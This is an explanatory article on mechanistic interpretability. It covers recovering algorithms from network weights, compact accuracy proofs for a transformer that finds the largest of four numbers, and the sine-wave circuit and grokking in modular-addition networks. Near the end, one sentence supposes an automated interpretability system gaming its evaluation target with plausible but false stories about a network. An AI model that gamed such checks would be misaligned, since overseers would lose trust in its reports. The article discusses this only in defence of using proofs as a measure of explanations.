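# When a Neural Network's Computation Has a Short, Discrete Description and When It Does Not

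## What a short, discrete description of a network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down a method for doing the task. The trained network may recognise objects or add numbers very well, and anyone with the file can inspect every weight, but a list of a million numbers does not by itself explain how the network produces its outputs.

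Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such an explanation by trying to recover, from a network's weights, the algorithm that turns input into output. They have found algorithms that fit on a page for some small networks, but have not found such an algorithm for others with only a few hundred weights. This difference matters for proving things about a network's behaviour, because a proof that uses the algorithm may be far shorter than a check of every input.

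### The parts of a network

A network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. Units affect one another through weighted connections. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the basic rule that one unit's influence on another is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. A unit typically adds up the influences that reach it and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

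A network that selects among several answers computes one number for each, called a logit. Its output is the answer with the largest logit.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. Its state is a vector (a list of numbers), and at every step it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old one and the next item, x: h_new = ReLU(W·h_old + U·x), where W and U are tables of weights.

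Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. An embedding table assigns each token a vector. This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from their streams. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, with one matrix multiplication, a ReLU or similar function, and a second matrix multiplication. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for each token that could come next.

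### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions for representation. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a classifier trained on them can recover it. A successful classifier establishes only this first condition. Second, the network must use that information, so that its performance drops when an experimenter removes it. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If the experimenter copies activations from an input that has the property into the network while it processes a different input, the network should become more likely to treat that second input as if it had the property.

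Features often do not match single units, partly because a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. This list is not unique, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes that such features are underdetermined when treated as mechanisms.

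A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that together carry out one behaviour. Attention weights are not enough to identify a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that they indicate where information may flow, but not whether the output depends on it. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing the activity of some part with zero, an average or some other value and seeing what changes. A circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full network's when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

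Faithfulness alone can mislead, because a faithful circuit may omit a backup part that does nothing until the main part fails. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two further tests from the literature, completeness and minimality. A circuit C is complete if removing any set of its parts K from both C and the whole model M leaves their scores on the task, F, close together, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K. A circuit that omits the backup will fail this test. A circuit is minimal if each of its parts affects the score once some other parts are removed. The three requirements can conflict, and sometimes no circuit meets them all.

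A circuit that meets these criteria is not yet an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes finding the responsible parts from interpreting them, which means stating the algorithm they carry out. A circuit with ten thousand weights could pass every ablation test without its discoverer knowing what it computes.

### Function and mechanism

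Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means adding them and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 plus 70 gives 17. A table of answers for every pair has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, while the rule takes one line. A network that answers every pair correctly therefore computes a function with a very short description, but that description doesn't specify how the network gets its answers.

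Suppose someone builds such a network by hand. It has 113 input units for the first number and 113 for the second, and one unit in each group is set to 1 and the rest to 0. For every pair (a, b) there is one hidden unit, which computes ReLU(c·(x_a + y_b − 1)), where x_a and y_b are the input units for a and b, and c is some positive number. This hidden unit has the value c if the inputs are a and b, and zero otherwise. Its only outgoing connection has weight 1/c and goes to the output for the correct answer to that pair. The correct answer therefore gets a logit of 1, and all the others get 0.

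If the builder picks a separate random c for each of the 12,769 hidden units, the outputs do not change, but an account that reproduces the hidden activations exactly must now list 12,769 unrelated numbers. The network still looks up each answer and never performs addition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The one-line rule meets the first standard perfectly but fails the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this distinction with the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed in 1982 for any information-processing machine: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how it is physically implemented. For a neural network, the physical level is matrix multiplication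 on a chip, which is well understood. A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about the algorithm the network uses.

### Length, discreteness and error

People who ask whether a network has a "simple" description tend to run several questions together.

A compact description is much shorter than the network's weights or a table of its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's size: parsimony (how many entities it posits), conciseness (how many bits it takes to write down) and complexity (how long the shortest program that generates it is). These measures can give very different results. For example, the answer table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits to write out, at nearly seven bits an entry, but a one-line program can print it.

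A network trained on modular addition is the output of a short program, which consists of the training code, the rule that generates the examples and the random seed. Running that program reproduces every weight, so by the measure of complexity such a network always has a short description. That description doesn't explain how the network adds, so the relevant length is that of an account of the mechanism.

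A discrete description uses finitely many symbols, states or rules, as a computer program does, and no real-valued quantities. Discrete descriptions can be long, like the answer table, and short ones can be continuous, like the equation for an ideal pendulum. In one sense, every network that runs on a digital computer is discrete, because the machine stores each number with finitely many digits, but a description at that level has an enormous number of states. Smolensky similarly argued that discrete and continuous machines can simulate each other, so the question is which kind of description is more useful for analysis.

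Descriptions also differ in where they hold and how closely. In one discrete description of the hand-built network, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the one that is on selects the answer. This description gives every answer correctly but leaves out the randomly chosen numbers. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one must also choose a metric for precision.

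Proofs are difficult because a guarantee needs a bound on the error for every input it covers. An account that is right on average over typical inputs supports only a prediction. For example, if an account gets each logit right to within 0.1, it determines the network's answer only on inputs where the top logit leads by more than 0.2.

### Symbols, approximations and recipes

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued in the 1980s about whether networks could be models of the mind. They were writing about human thought, so their positions apply to trained networks only by analogy. But they set out more clearly than most later work the possible expectations about whether a network has a short, discrete description.

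Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended what they called Classical models, which are defined by two claims. The first is that mental representations have a syntax, so that complex ones contain simpler ones as parts and get their meaning from them. The second is that mental processes operate on representations by virtue of that structure. Their example is a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape, however long P and Q are. In a network, a node labeled "A&B" might excite a node labeled "A", but the first node does not contain the second, and the labels are only there for the reader.

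Their main argument is from systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". This is predictable if the two thoughts consist of the same parts, but unexplained if each is an unstructured whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network at the level of its representations, though they accepted that a symbol system could run on a network as its hardware. A VAX, a computer of the time, is also made of elements that switch at thresholds, yet it is an ordinary stored-program machine at the level where it handles representations. They also did not accept graded or noisy behaviour as evidence against rules, since several deterministic rules can interact to produce it. Applied to a trained network, their argument suggests that where behaviour is systematic, the real numbers should implement symbols, and the network should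 have an exact discrete description in terms of those symbols.

Smolensky, by contrast, hypothesized that the state of the system is a vector of numbers that changes according to a differential equation, and that concepts are patterns of activity over many units. If so, a complete, formal and precise account is generally possible only at the level of the units. Accounts in terms of concepts and rules are still possible, but they will be incomplete, informal or inexact. He compared the unit-level account to quantum mechanics and the conceptual account to classical mechanics.

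His best illustration is a small network, built by hand with Mary Riley, that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. One group of units encodes whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same, and another encodes the combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time to settle, the network always arrives at the correct answer, as if Ohm's law were written inside it. Given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if that state violates Ohm's law. So Ohm's law is a short, discrete description of the network that holds exactly when the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, but not otherwise.

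Both sides agreed that the dispute depended on whether networks merely implement symbolic programs that account for their behaviour exactly. Smolensky conceded that his hypothesis would be wrong if they did. One can investigate this for any trained network by finding the best symbolic account of it and then looking for inputs on which that account fails.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that a compact account of either sort has to exist. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. But after training, millions of weights store what the network has learned, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They compared tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play, with Go, for which nobody knows a compact set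 of rules. Any small set of rules for Go leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

Their reason is that the world is full of particulars. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. They also reject the hope that a few variables could summarize a network, as temperature and pressure summarize a gas. That works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past states soon stop affecting their behavior, while each cell in a brain may be unique. They think we can instead understand the architecture, the learning rule and the objective.

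This argument is strong for networks whose task consists of many separate facts, but much weaker for a task like modular addition. It also does not rule out compact mechanisms for particular skills inside a large network. The recipe is an incomplete description too, because it yields the weights only when combined with the training data, which for image recognition is enormous. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks have compact descriptions.

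### What makes an explanation good

Researchers who find a compact account still need grounds for preferring it to rival accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a case in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at incompatible mechanisms. Their definition requires a mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps, and yield predictions that could fail.

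Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank the explanations that qualify by virtues taken from the philosophy of science. Accuracy is the probability an explanation gives to the observed data, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Another virtue is based on the physicist David Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity, meaning that no small edit increases this difference. For example, if a network always adds correctly modulo 113, changing "It adds modulo 113" to "It adds modulo 113, except on 3 and 4" makes the explanation longer and less accurate. Sparse autoencoders do less well by this standard because a researcher can keep adding features to the list, and some of the features have little effect on the output.

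Accuracy and simplicity usually trade off, and there are several proposals for handling this. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat interpretation as a constrained optimisation problem over faithfulness and complexity. Surprise accounting adds the length of the explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed bound on the network's performance and penalise it for the work needed to check the proof. No standard has won general acceptance, and in April 2026 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) noted that the field had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

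All of these criteria presuppose that there is an understandable description to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this presupposition the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on inputs outside their training data. The restriction to these networks matters because a network trained on random labels can only memorise them, and the shortest description of it may well be the list of those labels.

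## Finding the largest of four numbers: proof length against accuracy bound

Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour as a test of explanations, began with a network that picks the largest of four numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the network and used what they learned to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They wanted to know whether understanding a network could make a proof about it shorter than a check of every input. They chose a simple task because formal verification takes a lot of work.

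Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Each number is a token, the residual stream has 32 dimensions, and the answer comes from the logits at the last position. Gross and colleagues trained this architecture from 151 random seeds, each time on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the trained networks answer correctly on 99.92% of all inputs.

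### How the network finds the largest number

Because the network has only one layer, its whole computation can be written as five tables. The first is a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, with a row for the last token and a column for each token it might attend to. It is the product of four weight matrices. The network turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A second 64 × 64 table gives the amount each attended token adds to each of the 64 logits. A third gives the direct path, which is the last token's effect on the logits without attention. Two small tables cover the effect of position, which hardly matters. When the experimenters set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

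The attention table is close to a rank-one matrix. A matrix has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 64 + 64 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and gives the size of each, called its singular value. In the attention table the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. The row numbers of the largest term are nearly constant, and its column numbers rise steadily with the token. The score therefore depends on how large a number is and hardly at all on which token comes last.

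Raising a number by one raises its score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47, and nearly 98% of the total. The second table then does the copying. Its entry linking a token to that token's own logit is on average about 22 higher than the others, and is the largest in its row for every token above about 6. Copying may fail on sequences made up entirely of smaller numbers, which are about 0.01% of the inputs.

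The network attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. This description is short but not discrete, because attention varies continuously. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so the answer depends on the exact values in the copying table. Near ties like this cause much of the difficulty in the proofs.

### From an interpretation to a verifier

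Each proof has two components, C and Q. C is a program that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on a particular network gives a lower bound b, and the full proof is Q together with a record of that run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the program a verifier and write it as V(θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is the explanation.

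The bound holds even if the interpretation is wrong, because Q covers all possible weights, including those of networks that work differently. The interpretation only guides the choice of which inputs C groups together, which parts of the network it computes exactly, and which it approximates. On a network that found the largest number by another method, the same program would probably return a valid but useless bound close to zero.

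Wherever C does not compute a part of the network exactly, it must use the worst case for that part. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would most harm the network's performance. The proof counts an answer as correct only if it is still correct with those values.

Q is short and the same for every network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, and by how that number grows with the vocabulary v, the sequence length k and the width d of the residual stream. They measure tightness by the ratio of the bound to the true accuracy. Proof length does not include the time spent studying the network. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross stressed that a compact proof is quick to check but may be very hard to find. He also pointed out that the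 proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A description larger than the weights could still shorten the proof, as long as only a little of it mattered on each input.

Proving a lower bound on accuracy doesn't require understanding the network. With no computation, anyone can prove that accuracy is at least 0%. Running the network on half the inputs and finding it right on all of them proves at least 50%, and running it on every input gives the exact accuracy. An interpretation helps only if, for the same amount of computation, it proves a higher bound than the straight line between these extremes.

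No machine has yet checked these proofs from end to end. Gross told Filan that the argument for Q was on paper, though a proof assistant could handle it. Q is also about exact real numbers, while the network computes with rounded ones, and the paper leaves that gap to future work.

### From brute force to a cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible sequence. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%. Each number added to the sequence makes the set of possible inputs 64 times larger.

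To do better, the verifier has to cover many sequences with one check. Attention produces a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. Applied directly, this fact gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because it allows for a weighting that puts no weight on the largest number. Gross and colleagues therefore prove a sharper version that takes into account how softmax sets the weights. It concerns how far attention pushes the logit of any given wrong answer above that of the correct one. If a sequence contains two different fillers (numbers that are neither the largest nor in last place), this push lies between its values for the two sequences formed by using one of the fillers in both places.

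For example, if the network is right on 12, 12, 50, 20 and on 31, 31, 50, 20, with some margin for the effects of position, it must also be right on 12, 31, 50, 20. The first two sequences are called pure because they contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number, the filler. The verifier checks a relaxed version of each pure sequence, assuming the worst order of the tokens. This reduces the number of cases from 16.8 million to about 180,000. For each choice of largest number, last number and number of fillers, the verifier finds which fillers pass and certifies every sequence that uses only those fillers.

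This proof is cubic, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, a four-millionth of the number brute force needs, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. With the same number of operations, the baseline would guarantee about 0.00002%. The proof requires surprisingly little insight into the network. Gross told Filan that one only needs to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and can treat everything else as an error term.

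The computation saved over brute force grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on longer sequences, and reused the same proof strategies. For the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof guarantees accuracy of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and runs in under two minutes. Brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the number used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

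### Below cubic

A shorter proof cannot loop over every combination of largest number, last number and filler, so the verifier needs the finding that attention falls off exponentially as a number gets further below the largest. In the network the researchers examined most closely, copying the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 over any other. A filler with full attention could typically push some wrong answer up by about 43. If the filler is one below the largest number, it gets about a third as much attention and the push is around 13, still more than the lead of 7. If it is four below, the push is about 0.3.

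The verifier uses a gap, usually between 1 and 5. It groups all fillers at least that far below the largest number and assumes their worst-case effect on the logits. It counts any sequence with a filler inside the gap as an error, which excludes about 6.9% of sequences. The proof includes a table of gaps, which the verifier only has to check. Proof length therefore leaves out the work of finding the table, which takes longer than the brute-force proof when done in the obvious way. This is the paper's clearest example of how much work the length measure can omit.

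The verifier also has to bound sums without trying every combination of their variables. Suppose the total is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and there is time to loop over only two variables at once. Minimising f and g separately and adding the results gives a lower bound, but the two minima may use different values of y. For example, suppose f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while g is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The total is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10.

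The "mean+diff" trick avoids most of this loss. Let ḡ(y) be the average of g over z. Then

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

In the example, the right-hand side is exactly 0. In general, the trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, and the interpretation shows which parts of the network behave like this. The resulting sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%. Without the trick, a proof with the same number of operations guarantees 34.9%.

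The remaining proofs avoid multiplying out some of the weight matrices. They compute the dominant rank-one parts exactly and bound the rest using little compute. The averages over the 151 networks are as follows.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
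| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest bound on attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Cheapest bound on attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The proofs in the last five rows are no shorter than the sub-cubic proof at this size. The computation needed for the attention scores or the direct path grows more slowly with the size of the network, but the total still grows at the same rate because each proof multiplies out the copying table in full. These proofs are useful as experiments that show how much of the bound remains when the verifier has to rely on an understanding of the attention scores instead of computing them.

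### Does understanding shorten proofs?

To test this, Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour in full if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. A brute-force proof makes no structural assumptions, so it needs all 2³⁰ numbers, 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the small tables, about 2¹⁴ numbers.

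Across the 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, but some of it is built in, since a proof with fewer free numbers to enumerate has less to compute. Most of the drop in unexplained dimensions comes in the step from the brute-force proof to the cubic one, which required the least insight.

The evidence on faithfulness is more independent. A proof that treats the attention table as rank one is more faithful to some of the 151 networks than to others, because their tables are closer to rank one. Among proofs of the same kind and length, these networks get tighter bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of singular values that measures closeness to rank one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

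Pooling all the strategies reverses the pattern, so that proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It occurs here because proofs that use more understanding also compress more, and more compression worsens the bound unless the network is perfectly compressible. A low bound by itself is therefore weak evidence against an interpretation, and has to be compared with bounds from proofs of similar length.

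### Structureless error

Most of the lost accuracy in the shortest proofs comes from parts of the network that do almost nothing. Suppose an interpretation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of size 0.001. If their signs are independent and random, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 10. Someone who runs the network can observe that the sum is small, but a proof that neither adds up the terms nor shows that they cancel must allow for a sum of 10. Gross and colleagues call this structureless error.

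To bound the attention scores without multiplying out the four matrices, the proof first removes the one or two dominant directions from each matrix. What remains looks like noise. In the network studied most closely, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the true error is at most about a quarter of the effect of that increase. Both figures are for scores before the network divides them by √32.

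Bounding the error without computing the product is much harder. One method uses the fact that the largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the largest singular values, which gives a bound of 43. Another multiplies the matrices' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and gives 2,732. The best method they found works on two factors A and B at a time:

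largest difference within row r of AB ≤ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B).

Taking the absolute value makes the bound a worst case, because positive and negative terms that would have cancelled now add up. If the verifier has enough compute to multiply some of the matrices together first, this method gives a bound of 5.67, less than one step. If its computation must stay proportional to the number of weights, it has to apply the inequality repeatedly, and the bound becomes 97. The verifier must then allow for errors of about 14 steps, as if the network might rank 36 above 50, which is why the accuracy bound in the table falls from 67.5% to 31.6%.

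These remainders have slight structure. When the researchers replaced their entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference was about 1.31 ± 0.13, so the actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the random result. The excess is mostly among the larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training tolerates more noise there because a large maximum tends to exceed the runner-up by more. This structure increased the true error and did not help the proof.

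This problem would probably be more serious in larger networks. Here the errors pass only through matrix multiplications, and multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem with a manageable amount of computation. Gross told Filan that with nonlinear functions in between, one would have to consider all the ways those functions could interact, which takes about as much computation as running every input. The paper speculates that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors fail to build up across layers. If so, a description could be compact and nearly exact on every input anyone tries, and still support no useful guarantee.

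### What would not compress

Every attempt to avoid multiplying out the copying table failed. Its effect is easy to state, but unlike the attention table, it has no single dominant direction. It keeps 64 tokens apart while passing them through vectors of only 32 numbers, and Gross and colleagues say they do not understand how. They take such failures as evidence for their main conclusion, that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The claim that proofs provide understanding has less support. Replacing the direct path with its average over all last tokens barely weakens one proof, which confirms that the direct path depends little on the last token, but they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

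Nobody needs a proof to learn this network's accuracy, because a test on 10,000 random sequences would almost always come within a tenth of a percentage point of the right figure, far closer than the proven bound of 95.3%. Gross gave Filan two other reasons to want proofs. First, they cover rare inputs that a sample would miss. Filan replied that average accuracy is then the wrong thing to bound. Gross answered that the verifier handles groups of inputs separately, so one can weight the dangerous ones as heavily as one likes, though the bounds may become much worse. The cubic proof illustrates the difficulty, since it gives no information about whether the network is right on the nearly 5% of sequences it fails to certify. Second, an automated interpretability system could not easily game a proof target, because a plausible but false story about a network would not produce a short proof with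 a tight bound. This second reason seems the stronger one at present, and Gross said that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way of measuring explanations.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a similar network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu estimated the network's average probability of the correct answer as 0.99992, against a measured 0.99990, but with no guarantee. Gross also described projects to fine-tune networks to shrink the noise until a proof can tolerate it. Others have kept the guarantees and moved on to networks that add modulo a prime or multiply permutations. In all of this work people wrote the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the key bottleneck for larger models.

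## Modular addition: a network that adds with sine waves

Small transformers trained to add modulo 113 usually learn a method other than looking up each of the 12,769 answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks and found that it converts numbers to angles and adds the angles. The task has since become a standard test case for interpretability, and researchers still disagree about how many methods networks use for it.

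Nanda and colleagues studied a network with one attention layer, an MLP layer of 512 hidden units, and more than 220,000 weights. It takes the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and outputs its answer at the last position. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Adding angles

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2π/113. Moving past 112 leads back to 0, as in addition modulo 113. To add two numbers, one adds their angles and reads off the number at the resulting position. The same procedure works with w = 2πk/113 for any whole number k from 1 to 112. This k, called the frequency, is the number of places around the circle from one number to the next. Because 113 is prime, every number still gets its own place.

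The network's embedding table supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a on the circle, and does the same for b. The coordinates of the sum follow from two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both identities multiply a function of a by a function of b, which no linear step can do, so this work falls to the attention and MLP layers. The last step scores each candidate answer c:

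cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

Each output has a fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, and the score is a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has. It equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. The network does this for a few frequencies at once and adds the results, so the logit for c is approximately

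Σₖ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and each αₖ is positive.

This description is short but not discrete. The angles, cosines and logits are real-valued, and a whole number appears only at the end, when one picks the largest logit. Picking the largest also makes the method tolerant of error. Every cosine in the sum peaks at the same c, so the formula gives the right answer for any positive values of the αₖ. Other errors change the answer only if they exceed the gap between the correct logit and the next largest.

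### Why the network needs several frequencies

With a single frequency, the correct answer's logit is only slightly higher than its neighbours'. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. If k = 1, the logit for 17 is cos(0) = 1, while the logits for 16 and 18, one place away on the circle, are cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so 17 leads by only about 0.0015. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that high scores for neighbouring numbers make a single circle imprecise.

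Choosing another frequency only changes which numbers score closest to 17. With k = 14, the scores of 16 and 18 fall to about 0.71, but 9 and 25, which differ from 17 by 8, get 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. For every choice of k, the score of 17 is 0.0015 above the next highest.

A network could enlarge this lead by multiplying its logits by several thousand, but training penalises large weights. Adding frequencies that have different neighbours enlarges the lead with smaller weights. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have weight 1, the logit for 17 is 5, and the logits for its closest rivals, 1 and 33, are about 2.59. The lead is then about 2.4, more than 1,500 times as large as before.

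The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four random frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. They also found networks that use just one frequency, but only at the extremes of the training settings they tried.

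### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found these waves with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are strong in the embedding table, and the later layers make significant use of five. The map from the hidden units to the logits is close to a rank-10 matrix, with one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. The approximation error is less than 0.55% of the map's size.

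The formula for the logits, with its five αₖ fitted to the network, explains 95% of their variance. Replacing the real logits with the formula's lowers the network's loss on unseen pairs, which measures how little probability it gives to correct answers, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Ablations also support the formula. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowers it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer's output makes the network do worse than if it gave every answer the same probability.

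So the unexplained 5% of the logits is mostly noise that slightly worsens the network's performance. This is good evidence for the interpretation, though not a proof. The interpretation describes the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and simple formulas fit most of the hidden units, but it does not explain how the ReLU units compute the required products.

### Grokking

The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

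Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while the mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the sine-wave method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those frequencies, so it rises as the network starts to depend on them.

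These measures divide training into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises. Its training loss and excluded loss both fall, so it does not yet rely on the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, a circuit forms. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. In the cleanup phase, up to about epoch 14,000, the network loses what it memorised, and the test loss drops suddenly after thousands of epochs of gradual change.

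Nanda and colleagues attribute these changes to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it up. Once the sine-wave circuit fits the training pairs, the memorised answers barely reduce the loss further but require large weights, so weight decay gradually removes them. In support of this, their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and weaker decay made grokking take much longer. With enough training data, there was no delay.

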